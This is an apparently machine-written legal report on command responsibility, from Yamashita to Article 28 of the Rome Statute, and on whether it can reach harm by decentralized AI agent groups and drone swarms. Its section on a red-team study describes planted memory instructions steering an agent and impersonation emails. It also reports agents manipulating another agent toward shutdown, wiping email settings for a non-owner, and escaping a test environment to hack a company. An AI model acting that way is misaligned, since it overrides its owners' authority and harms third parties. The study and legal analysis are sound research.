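# Legal responsibility for harm caused by decentralized groups of autonomous AI agents

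## What command responsibility is and where it came from

The law has not settled who is responsible when a decentralized group of AI agents causes harm. The question involves international criminal law, domestic criminal law and the law of compensation. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, machines or messages. In a decentralized group, many agents coordinate by interacting with one another, and no agent or person directs the whole. Such a group may do serious damage that nobody chose. A criminal court normally asks who did the act or who ordered it, and here there may be no good answer.

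Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his control, even if he did not take part in the crimes, order them or want them. Lawyers also call it superior responsibility, because it can apply to civilian leaders as well as military officers. So far as anyone has reported, no court or tribunal has applied it to an AI system. Everything judges have settled about it concerns people in charge of other people, so any extension to machines has to be argued by analogy.

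### From the Yamashita trial to the Rome Statute

The idea that officers answer for their men dates back to at least 1439, when an order of Charles VII of France made a captain responsible for a soldier's offence as if the captain had committed it himself. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) cited this order in its 2005 judgment on the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 gave the rights of lawful combatants only to forces whose commander was "responsible for his subordinates", but they set no penalty for a commander who failed in that responsibility. Until the Second World War, international law linked a commander's responsibility to his State's duty to ensure that its forces obeyed the laws of war.

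That changed with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender in September 1945. An American military commission tried him in Manila that autumn. The court papers in *United States, In re Yamashita*, a casebook entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross, show that the prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops. The first was a plan to massacre much of the population of Batangas Province, with more than 25,000 unarmed victims. The prosecutors alleged that Yamashita had failed in his duty to control his troops and had thereby permitted the atrocities, but they did not allege in the charge that he had committed or ordered any of them.

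Yamashita replied that he had known nothing because his communications were poor and the enemy was pressing him hard. The prosecutors answered that he had a duty to find out, and that if he could not control his troops he should have told his superiors. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948) records that they also argued from ordinary negligence law that anyone in control of a "dangerous instrumentality" who fails to take due care to protect others is responsible for the consequences. The prosecutors were referring to an army, but their argument would apply at least as well to a machine.

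On 7 December 1945 the commission convicted him for failing to provide the effective control that the circumstances required, and sentenced him to hang. His lawyers appealed unsuccessfully for clemency. They pointed out that the commission had not found that he knew of the crimes, and said he would therefore die for "unintentional ordinary negligence".

The United States Supreme Court let the conviction stand in February 1946. The majority held that the law of war obliges a commander to take measures that are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances, and said they were not weighing the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and organization and had then condemned him for the disorder that followed. He added that the case would look entirely different if there had been some element of knowledge.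 Yamashita was executed on 23 February.

The rule the case established is still in dispute. International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer* summarizes the Supreme Court's decision as a ruling that Yamashita should have known of the crimes, although the passages the majority relied on concern the duty to control troops. Some scholars see the case as a conviction without fault. Meloni (2007), in *Command Responsibility*, instead sees an underlying assumption that he must have either secretly ordered or acquiesced in atrocities on that scale. Later post-war courts did not agree on a standard either. In the High Command trial of German generals, the judges required personal neglect amounting to "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing. The judges who tried the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda thought it enough that a commander should have learned of the crimes through ordinary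 diligence.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, was the first treaty to spell out the doctrine. Article 87 obliges States to require military commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol, to suppress them where necessary and to report them. This duty covers breaches by soldiers and by "other persons under their control". Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors if they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. The sanction may be criminal or merely disciplinary. A commander's duties under the laws of war are therefore broader than his criminal liability, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* warns against confusing the two.

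The United Nations Security Council set up a tribunal for Yugoslavia in 1993 and one for Rwanda in 1994. Both statutes contain the same sentence on superiors (Article 7(3) for Yugoslavia and Article 6(3) for Rwanda). A superior is not relieved of criminal responsibility if he "knew or had reason to know" of a subordinate's crime, past or imminent, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish the perpetrator. The sentence does not distinguish between military and civilian superiors. According to the ICRC fact sheet *Command responsibility and failure to act*, the rule is now customary law in civil wars as well as wars between States, so it does not depend on any one treaty. The most recent major version is in the Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), where Article 28 divides the doctrine into two parts.

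### The elements

Three elements recur in the case law. The ICTY judges in the Čelebići case of 1998, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia, listed them in the form that later judgments repeat:

1. There is a superior-subordinate relationship. The superior has effective control over the subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish his crimes, whatever either man's formal title.
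2. The superior has actual or constructive knowledge. He knew of the crimes, or the law treats him as knowing because he had reason to know or should have known.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures, meaning the steps within his power that the law expects of him, to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.

Besides these three elements, command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed an underlying crime. Judges often left this condition off the list because it was so obvious in wartime cases, but a later ICTY chamber added it as a fourth element in the case of the Srebrenica commander Naser Orić. Meloni explains that a superior who neglects his troops, however badly, is therefore not criminally liable under this doctrine if no international crime occurs, although an attempt can be enough. A superior who did everything materially possible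 is also not liable, even if his troops committed crimes.

Article 28 also requires causation, meaning that the crimes must be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. According to Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* (2016), the ICC trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, listed six elements by counting causation, the underlying crime and the accused's status as a commander separately. The prosecution must prove all six.

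### Military commanders and other superiors

The two halves of Article 28 share a good deal of wording, and the differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Article 28(a) | Article 28(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | A military commander, or a person effectively acting as one | A superior in any other relationship of superior and subordinate |
| Over whom | Forces under his effective command and control, or effective authority and control | Subordinates under his effective authority and control |
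| State of mind | He knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | He knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Link to his field of work | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within his effective responsibility and control |
| Causation | The crimes resulted from his failure to exercise control properly | The same |
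| Failure | He did not do everything necessary, reasonable and within his power to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities | The same |

The row on state of mind matters most. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law*, a Cambridge University Press textbook, calls this difference the core of the split between military commanders and civilian superiors. The "should have known" standard covers a commander who was merely careless about finding out. The bar is this low for a practical reason. Amann, in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, cites the criminal lawyer Roger Clark, who thought that a test of actual knowledge alone would invite commanders "to see and hear no evil". For a civilian superior, the prosecution must show that he had clear information and ignored it, which Meloni treats as gross negligence or recklessness.

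ICC judges have read Article 28(a) to cover leaders of rebel groups and militias with a military-style hierarchy and a chain of command, as well as commanders of official armies. The chief executive of a company that builds or runs AI agents has no forces in that sense, so only Article 28(b) could apply to him, and its requirements are harder for a prosecutor to meet. If the warning signs were in system logs that nobody at the company had read, a military commander in his position might be guilty because he should have had them read, but the executive would be guilty only if clear information had reached him and he chose to disregard it. The prosecutor would also have to show that the crimes concerned activities for which the executive was responsible.

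### Liability for the crime or for neglect

Lawyers have never fully agreed on what the convicted superior is guilty of. Some hold that he is guilty of the subordinate's crime, such as murder, roughly as an accomplice is, while others hold that he is guilty only of his own neglect, which the murder makes punishable.

Several national laws from the end of the Second World War took the first view. A French ordinance of 1944, for example, classed superiors who had tolerated their subordinates' war crimes as accomplices. Early ICTY judgments likewise called superiors responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, without much discussion of what that word meant. In the Halilović case, the prosecution had charged Halilović with murder over the killing of 33 civilians in the village of Grabovica, and of 29 civilians and a prisoner of war in Uzdol, in September 1993. The judges considered the meaning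 of "for", found the post-war cases divided, and concluded that command responsibility is responsibility for an omission. The commander is responsible for his failure to act, "not as though he had committed the crime himself", although the gravity of his subordinates' crimes affects the gravity of his own failure.

Other chambers adopted this reasoning, although it did not decide the case. The judges acquitted Halilović because the prosecution had not proved that the killers were under his command, as SENSE's news report from the tribunal, *Sefer Halilovic Not Guilty of Crimes in Grabovica and Uzdol*, explains. The Orić case showed how much the reasoning can matter. In 2006 the trial judges convicted Orić of failing in his duty as a superior, not of the murders and cruel treatment he had failed to prevent, and sentenced him to two years. The prosecution, which had asked for eighteen, argued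 on appeal that the short sentence resulted from a mistake about the nature of his liability. The Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2008 for other reasons.

The wording of Article 28 supports the opposite view. A superior "shall be criminally responsible for crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court" that his subordinates commit as a result of his failure of control. Meloni observes that, read literally, this makes him responsible, and punishable, for the subordinates' crime itself. The Bemba trial judges also stressed that the text ties the commander to the crimes, but they added that he does not "commit" them and called his liability *sui generis*, of its own kind. They convicted Bemba of murder, rape and pillage in 2016, and the Appeals Chamber reversed the verdict two years later. Responsibility for the crime is the prevailing reading of Article 28, but ICC judges have not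 been wholly consistent. In an earlier decision, on the former Ivorian president Laurent Gbagbo, they described Article 28 as liability for violating duties in relation to other people's crimes.

Neither view fits every case. A superior who knows that a massacre is coming and lets it happen closely resembles an accomplice. One who first hears of it a week later and punishes nobody cannot have contributed to it. Meloni therefore proposes liability close to complicity for a superior who knowingly fails to prevent a crime, and liability for breach of duty alone for one who fails to punish it. She urges caution where the superior was only negligent. German law already separates the cases in part. Its 2002 code of international crimes makes failure to control subordinates and failure to report their crimes separate offences.

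The neglect view is more promising for applying the doctrine to machines because it places the wrong in a person's failure to act. A court can then look for the guilty mind, the mental state that a crime requires, in that person. But the neglect view still requires an underlying crime. In the 2008 Hadžihasanović appeal, excerpted in *Superior responsibility*, IRMCT's digest of the tribunals' case law, the judges called the gravity of the subordinate's crime an "essential consideration" in weighing the superior's own conduct.

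### What the doctrine does not cover

The same event can trigger criminal, civil and state responsibility. In a criminal case, a court punishes an individual, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including some degree of personal fault. Judges at the ICTY insisted that command responsibility also requires personal fault and is not strict liability, which is liability without fault. Civil liability is about compensation. The defendant can be a company, carelessness is often enough, and under some rules the claimant need not show fault at all. State responsibility is a country's liability for breaches of international law by its soldiers, officials or other agents. It typically leads to reparation, with no finding of guilt against any individual. The Yamashita prosecutors deliberately combined the three, arguing that if a whole nation can owe damages for the acts of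 its agents, a general should answer for his troops. His lawyers objected that a standard of fault sufficient for awarding damages may not be sufficient for a death sentence.

The doctrine also covers only international crimes, which at the ICC are chiefly genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. War crimes require an armed conflict, and crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Commercial AI agents that rig prices, break into a competitor's network or wipe a hospital's records in peacetime may do enormous harm, and someone may be prosecuted or sued for it under national law, but such conduct will very rarely amount to an international crime. For most harm of this kind, command responsibility can serve only as an analogy.

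The main exception is autonomous weapons that select and attack targets in war, because war is the setting the doctrine was made for. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani traces the doctrine from Yamashita through Article 86 to Article 28 and finds its elements hard to apply even to these weapons. He argues that a commander and a weapon are hard to describe as superior and subordinate, and that "should have known" presumes an understanding of the system that many commanders do not have.

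## How a group of AI agents can cause harm that nobody decided on

A group of AI agents counts as a decentralized collective only if no agent or person directs the whole group. Someone will usually have built the agents, switched them on and given them a task, but that person directs the group only if he or she also chooses what it does as it goes along. For example, a hundred drones sent to look for enemy radars are a decentralized collective if they divide up the search among themselves, but not if their commander assigns each drone its own radar.

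Military writers call groups of this kind swarms, but the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2020) found no agreed definition of the word. Its own definition, robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal, also covers groups with a leader. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes centralized swarms from decentralized ones. In a centralized swarm, a lead unit commands all the others, or orders pass down through several layers. In a decentralized swarm, the units settle who does what by something like a vote or an auction, or each responds to the units around it. Software agents can also form decentralized groups by exchanging messages, and they need not share a goal.

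Emergent harm is harm that no single agent or person chose and that results from how agents interact. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) explains that a small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the group because each member keeps reacting to the others and so changes what they react to next.

The cleanest laboratory evidence comes from a harmless game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put language-model agents in groups of 24 and paired them at random each round. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a short list, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. With ten letters to choose from, the groups still settled on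 a single letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters. The agents showed no preference in the first round, when they had no history, but the groups still ended up on one letter more often than the other because of how agents responded to their past. With one pair of letters, an agent with a certain mixed record picked M 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror image of that record picked Q only 45% of the time. Later rounds reinforced the advantage. A developer who tested the agents one at a time, with blank memories, would not have found this bias. Bariach (2026) similarly argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay with Harry Law, that making AI well behaved one model at a time is not enough once agents collaborate.

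### Malfunctions, separate faults and hidden leaders

Much of the harm that groups of agents do comes from individual agents failing on their own, so it is not emergent. If a drone in a group fires on a bus because its camera failed, it would have done the same flying alone. Harm can also be large without being emergent. If a thousand agents each wrongly delete one customer's file, the damage is the sum of a thousand separate errors.

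One way to tell whether harm was emergent is to imagine that the agents had never exchanged messages or reacted to one another. If the harm would have been much the same, it was not emergent. The test requires some care because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake at once and look coordinated when they are not.

A hidden leader is harder to rule out, as the forum Moltbook showed. It opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, and within days they appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced most of this to humans, though many people had taken it for spontaneous machine behaviour. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists that people could post directly as any agent.

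Li used the timing of posts to estimate which Moltbook agents were acting on their own. Agents normally woke up at set intervals of four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless a person keeps prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person had probably stepped in. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

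Timing is indirect evidence, since an owner can prompt an agent on a schedule and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Li checked it using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular posting records, far above the usual share.

A person can also steer a group without giving it orders. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had settled on one letter and added a few agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these, the whole group switched. An onlooker would have seen the group change its habits by itself, although whoever planted the agents had chosen the outcome. Anyone investigating harm by an apparently leaderless group should therefore look for such a person first. If there is one, and they wanted the harm, a court may be able to convict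 them under the ordinary rules on ordering or taking part in a crime, without considering command responsibility.

### Where the human decision sits in a drone swarm

Even when a group of agents has no leader, people make choices that shape what it does. One of the most important is the composition rule, which turns the members' readings or votes into one group action. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that this rule determines where a human decision can later be found. He starts with an attack in which the human decisions are easy to find. When Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, each drone reportedly had its own pilot. As drones take over more of the targeting, he expects the location of the human decision to depend on which of three composition patterns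 the designers have chosen.

In a small team where every member must confirm the target, the drones attack only if each one's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli thinks responsibility is fairly easy to trace here because a human confirmation is recorded for each drone. Small Ukrainian drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war. Oktenli's conclusion depends on people doing the confirming. If three drones confirm a target to one another with no pilot involved, there are only the drones' readings and no human decision to trace.

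A larger drone attack may succeed even if only some of the drones hit their targets. The planners expect to lose many drones and judge the result by the group as a whole. One drone's conduct is then not enough to determine whether the attack was lawful, and responsibility is spread across the whole group. The clearest remaining human decisions are the choice to launch and the earlier choice of how many hits would count as success.

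A swarm in which one drone leads and the rest follow is, strictly speaking, centralized. Whoever set the leader's parameters made the human decision, so that decision is easy to find, but anyone who deceives the leader also deceives every follower. For Oktenli, the open question is whether the person who set up the leader understood what the followers would do.

In all three patterns, engineers and commanders set the rule before the drones take off. A commander cannot trace a bad strike to a human decision that the design never required.

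A group's error rate depends heavily on its decision rule. Suppose three drones are looking at a civilian truck, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a military one. If all three must agree before they attack, the group errs only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If a majority is enough, the group also errs when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%), for a total of 2.8%. If any one drone can trigger the attack, the group errs unless all three are right, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. If two drones follow the decision of a leader, the group errs as often as the leader does, 10% of the time.

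The drones are equally good in every version, so the designer's choice of rule alone raises the risk to the truck from one in a thousand to more than one in four. But requiring all three drones to agree makes the group miss more real targets. If each drone fails to recognize a real military truck 10% of the time, the group will let 27.1% of them go, which gives a commander under pressure a reason to prefer a looser rule.

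The low figures also depend on the drones making their mistakes independently. In practice they may share a map, a recognition model or data from one sensor.

| Rule | Independent errors | Shared input also fools all three in 1 case in 100 | All errors come from one shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 27.8% | 10% |

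If the drones' only source of error is one shared input that is wrong 10% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, and three confirmations are no more reliable than one. Even a shared failure in 1% of cases makes the strictest rule about eleven times as dangerous as it would be if the drones' errors were independent. An enemy who has completely corrupted the input can fool all three drones every time. Oktenli considers this realistic in a long war, where each side has months to distort what the other's sensors pick up, and he warns that even a tamper-proof log cannot show whether the drones' observations were true.

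### What an operator can change

Verbruggen doubts that a commander can make up for a poor design by stepping in during the attack. She argues that the swarm as a whole is an abstraction, and that only the individual drones physically exist. An operator can change how the drones respond to one another and to their surroundings, but cannot command or program the swarm as such.

Suppose a swarm of drones is drifting towards a village. The operator can switch it to a different pre-programmed tactic. He can alter a parameter, such as the distance the drones keep from one another, although engineers mostly do this during development because the results are hard to predict. He can take over one drone by remote control and hope the others respond to it. Or he can change the drones' environment, such as by adding a virtual marker for an area they should avoid. In each case he changes something that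 individual drones react to, then waits to see what the group does.

A swarm also needs time to rearrange itself after a command, and operators often have a poor idea of what state it is in. Repeated orders to regroup can scatter a partly broken-up swarm even more, so it may be best to send no further orders. Some researchers whom Verbruggen cites doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission that had turned dangerous. Project Ploughshares' 2025 article *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* likewise asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time.

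According to Hälterlein, the US Department of Defense presented its Perdix micro-drones, 103 of which it flew in a 2016 test, as having a shared "distributed brain", with commanders addressing the swarm and not the individual drone. This description is probably compatible with the account above, though it seems to contradict it. A commander can give the swarm a mission as though it were one thing, but software still has to turn that mission into rules for each drone, and what the group does depends on how those rules interact.

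Testing before launch does not remove the difficulty, because engineers can check that each drone meets its specification but, Verbruggen reports, cannot verify the group's behaviour from the programming of its members. She did not think such verification was impossible in principle, and noted that engineers were working on it. She also forecast that operational swarms were still decades away, but Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. Hälterlein, however, cautions against taking manufacturers' claims about such systems at face value.

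### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make six software agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a long-term memory and the ability to run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared a server on the chat platform Discord, and Doug and Mira shared another. The team found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies, plus five cases in which the attack failed or the agents did something the researchers had not planned.

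The longest episode began with a false alarm. Some of the agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, so their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The two kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The waste was small, roughly a short novel's worth of text, but the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

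Another researcher became a hidden leader by persuading Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in Ash's memory. The researcher could edit the online document at any time, and new "holidays" soon appeared in it, with instructions for how agents should behave on those days. On one holiday, Ash tried to get Flux to shut down by sending it a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned. It then shared the link with Jarvis without being prompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence a second agent.

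In a real-life version of the corrupted input, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but to check it they asked the Discord account itself to confirm that it was genuine, and then treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation. If the account had really been stolen, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

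On another occasion, the two agents improved each other's behaviour. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, although nobody had told them to agree on a policy.

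Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another agent's action, which then affects a person. Their main example involves only one agent, Ash, which wiped its own email setup to protect a secret at the request of someone who was not its owner. The blame might lie with the person who asked, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers whose software framework let the agent run any command, or the company that trained the model. The researchers also list the agent itself, although they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. They call the question a central unresolved problem and do not choose among the candidates.

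The researchers also say that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the study was meant to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. In most of the harmful episodes, a researcher had deliberately started the problem. The study is therefore good evidence that harm can spread between agents, including agents with different owners, but much weaker evidence that serious harm arises without anyone deliberately starting it. The policy that Doug and Mira agreed on, the clearest example of an unplanned group outcome, was beneficial.

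### Three test cases

This report applies the law to the same three imaginary cases throughout. In all of them, nobody wanted the harm, there was no hidden leader, and no agent had a fault that would have caused the harm by itself.

**Case A: a military drone swarm under one commander.** During a war, a commander launches a decentralized swarm with orders to destroy air-defence vehicles in a certain area. The drones share what they see and attack once enough of them agree on a target. One drone makes a doubtful identification, classifying a column of ambulances as air-defence vehicles. Its report makes neighbouring drones more likely to do the same, and their reports influence others, until enough drones agree and the swarm attacks. The commander did not select the ambulances. Hälterlein notes that at least eleven states had announced swarm programmes by 2021, so the case is plausible.

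**Case B: a large fleet of agents run by one company.** A company uses several thousand copies of its own model to reduce its clients' storage costs. Some agents list files that seem to be unused, others check the lists, and others delete the files. The checking agents start to treat a file's appearance on two lists as confirmation that it is unused, while the listing agents start to copy from one another. The fleet erases a hospital's patient records, which harms patients. The company can read every message and switch off the whole fleet, but no employee approved the deletion. Fleets of this size already exist. Davenport (2026) reports in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem, and doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* (2026) followed a real incident in which agents left a test environment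 and hacked another company.

**Case C: an open network of agents with many owners and nobody in charge.** Thousands of people and firms connect their agents to a public network, where the agents exchange tips. The developer who built an agent, the deployer who put it to use and the owner it acts for may be three different parties in several countries. Each owner can switch off only his own agent, so no one can shut them all down. One tip that spreads widely is to resend a request if an online service is slow. This is sensible for any one agent, but when a service that pharmacies use to check prescriptions slows down one morning, thousands of agents repeat their requests, which slows it further and prompts more repeats. The service fails for two days, and some patients die without their medicine. The nearest real example of such a network is Moltbook, although people were behind much of what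 happened there.

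## Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate who commits a crime

Under command responsibility, a superior answers only for crimes that his subordinates commit. In all three test cases the agents did the damage, so a prosecutor using this doctrine against the person in charge would have to show that an AI agent can be a subordinate and that what it did was a crime. The main dispute over both questions concerns autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) answers yes to both, and *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) answers no to both.

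Neither side argues that an autonomous weapon should itself be prosecuted. *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?* (Weigend, 2023) concludes that criminal liability requires conscious, moral agency, which autonomous weapons lack. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes this as the dominant position in international law. The dispute is about whether the conduct of a machine that cannot be guilty can still count as the crime for which a human is held responsible.

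### The case for treating a weapon like a soldier

Buchan and Tsagourias write about software that chooses its own targets once someone has released it into a network. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility's network had no connection to the internet, so nobody could send the worm new instructions once it was inside. A commander who releases such a weapon into a changing environment may neither intend a war crime nor know that one will follow, which is why they turn to command responsibility. Their argument has four steps:

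1. Soldiers are subordinates because they work within an organized system of command and control. The system includes people, equipment, training, procedures and legal authority. Through it a commander plans operations, gives orders, monitors the results and corrects mistakes.
2. Soldiers make decisions of their own, but the system limits those decisions. Their independence does not stop them from being subordinates.
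3. An autonomous weapon also operates within such a system. People program it, deploy it and can often supervise it, and they set limits on its decisions even if it learns as it goes.
4. A commander's relationship with the weapon is therefore analogous to his relationship with a soldier. He controls soldiers through personal, physical and institutional means and the weapon through technical ones, but he controls both.

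Buchan and Tsagourias also distinguish malfunction from disobedience. Soldiers' disobedience is evidence that their commander does not control them. A weapon that hits the wrong target has usually carried out its order but processed information differently from what the commander expected, so they do not think the error by itself places the weapon outside his command. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the commander's framework. The swarm in case A was not rogue by this test, because it attacked the ambulances while carrying out its order to destroy air-defence vehicles.

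*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) goes further, arguing that judges should recognize AI systems as "digital subordinates" and treat developers, procurement officers and operators as possible commanders alongside military officers. The paper presents this as an adaptation of existing doctrine rather than a new rule, but the adaptation would be large. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to recommend targets. A person formally has the final say over such recommendations, so there is a human decision close to the harm, whereas the swarm in case A attacks without one.

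### Control of people and control of tools

Spadaro starts from the wording of the treaties. Additional Protocol I refers to "persons" under a commander's control. Article 28 refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and commentators understand "forces" to mean organized armed forces, groups and units. The relationship between commander and subordinate is usually understood as one between individuals.

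She also thinks that the analogy with soldiers would make any weapon a subordinate. A commander can replace an autonomous weapon, withdraw it, or limit where and when it is used, but he can do the same with a howitzer. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a howitzer makes no decisions for a command system to limit. That seems right, but their argument then depends on the weapon's ability to decide, and Spadaro denies that this ability makes it anything like a soldier.

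In her view, commanders rely on qualities in soldiers that weapons lack. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense, a basic morality, and the ability to apply general rules to new situations. Where training is not enough, the threat of punishment may deter them. Authority also passes down the chain of command through people, each of whom takes on responsibility for the use of force. She quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who holds that the difference between a weapon and a human being is "not quantitative but qualitative", because only the human has legal obligations. On this view, controlling a tool is different in kind from controlling people, and making a weapon more capable does not bring it closer to being a soldier.

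Spadaro cites a study at the Dutch Ministry of Defence in which personnel tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. She argues that such impressions do not change the weapon's legal status.

Her point about legal obligations has held up better than her point about common sense. Doug and Mira, the software agents that agreed to refuse suspicious requests, were at least roughly applying a general rule to a new situation. A commander could explain the laws of war to such an agent in ordinary language, but could not count on it to follow them. The agent would still have no duties under those laws, and a court martial would mean nothing to it. As agents improve, the case against treating them as subordinates will have to rest more on their legal status and less on what they cannot do.

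Spadaro's position is the stronger reading of current law. The words "forces" and "subordinates" leave a little room for argument, but judges have applied them only to people.

### Whether the physical act is enough

Even if a weapon could be a subordinate, it would also have to commit a crime. Most crimes require a physical element (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias consider two ways a weapon's actions could count as a crime.

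One approach is to say that the weapon has a kind of guilty mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. They suggest that a weapon can be aware of circumstances it senses and certain of consequences its programmers have coded into it. This would not help in case A, because the drones had classified the ambulances as air-defence vehicles. Even if a classification counts as knowledge, the swarm "knew" that it was attacking a military target.

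They prefer an approach that does not require a guilty mind. It defines a crime as a wrongful act and treats blame for the act as a separate question. A weapon that directly targets civilians has committed the wrongful act, and they consider this enough to hold the commander responsible if the other elements are present.

They support this with four arguments, some stronger than others. One is that commanders have to intervene before a crime is complete, often without knowing who is involved or what those people intend. This is true, but it concerns when the duty to act begins. A conviction comes later, when a court can examine whether there was a crime. Another is that tribunals have applied the doctrine to inchoate crimes, which are uncompleted crimes such as attempts. But someone who attempts murder has a guilty mind, while a machine that kills by mistake has none, even though it has caused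 a death. A court could therefore accept liability in the first case without accepting it in the second.

Buchan and Tsagourias give most weight to the view that command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect. If the wrong is the commander's failure to act, it is not obvious why the killer's state of mind should matter. However, even the tribunal judges who favoured this view required an underlying crime.

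Their remaining argument is about soldiers who have an excuse. Many legal systems distinguish excuses from justifications. A soldier who kills in self-defence has a justification, so the killing is lawful and his commander is not liable for it. A soldier who kills civilians while insane has an excuse, which means the killing is still unlawful but he is not to blame for it. Meloni argues that his superior can still be liable for failing to prevent the killing or to refer it to the authorities, though not for failing to punish him, since he may not be punished. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the doctrine does not depend on the subordinate's guilt, so the subordinate could be a machine.

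Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, while a machine's inability to form a guilty mind is permanent. Taken alone, this is not a very good answer. If a commander is liable when one insane soldier in a thousand kills civilians, it would be odd to acquit him because the whole unit was insane, since knowingly arming such a unit would seem worse.

Her reply is more convincing if it is about the kind of defect rather than how common it is. An insane soldier who shoots villagers because voices tell him to usually intends to kill them. The elements of murder may all be present, but he has an excuse. A machine has no intention to excuse. It is more like a sane soldier who fires at an ambulance because he honestly takes it for a missile launcher. That soldier does not need an excuse, because he lacked the guilty mind that the war crime requires, so there is no underlying crime for his commander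 to answer for. If the physical act were enough, the same commander could be liable when a drone made the same mistake. There may be good reasons for such a rule, such as the risk that every copy of the drone will repeat the error, but they support a special rule about dangerous machines and do not show that the existing rule on subordinates covers such machines.

Some insane soldiers do not even understand that they are shooting at people. These cases give Buchan and Tsagourias better support, because the soldiers lack a guilty mind and many people would still want the commander held responsible. But a commander who deliberately uses such a soldier to kill is already liable under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute. That provision covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", wording that Article 28 does not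 contain.

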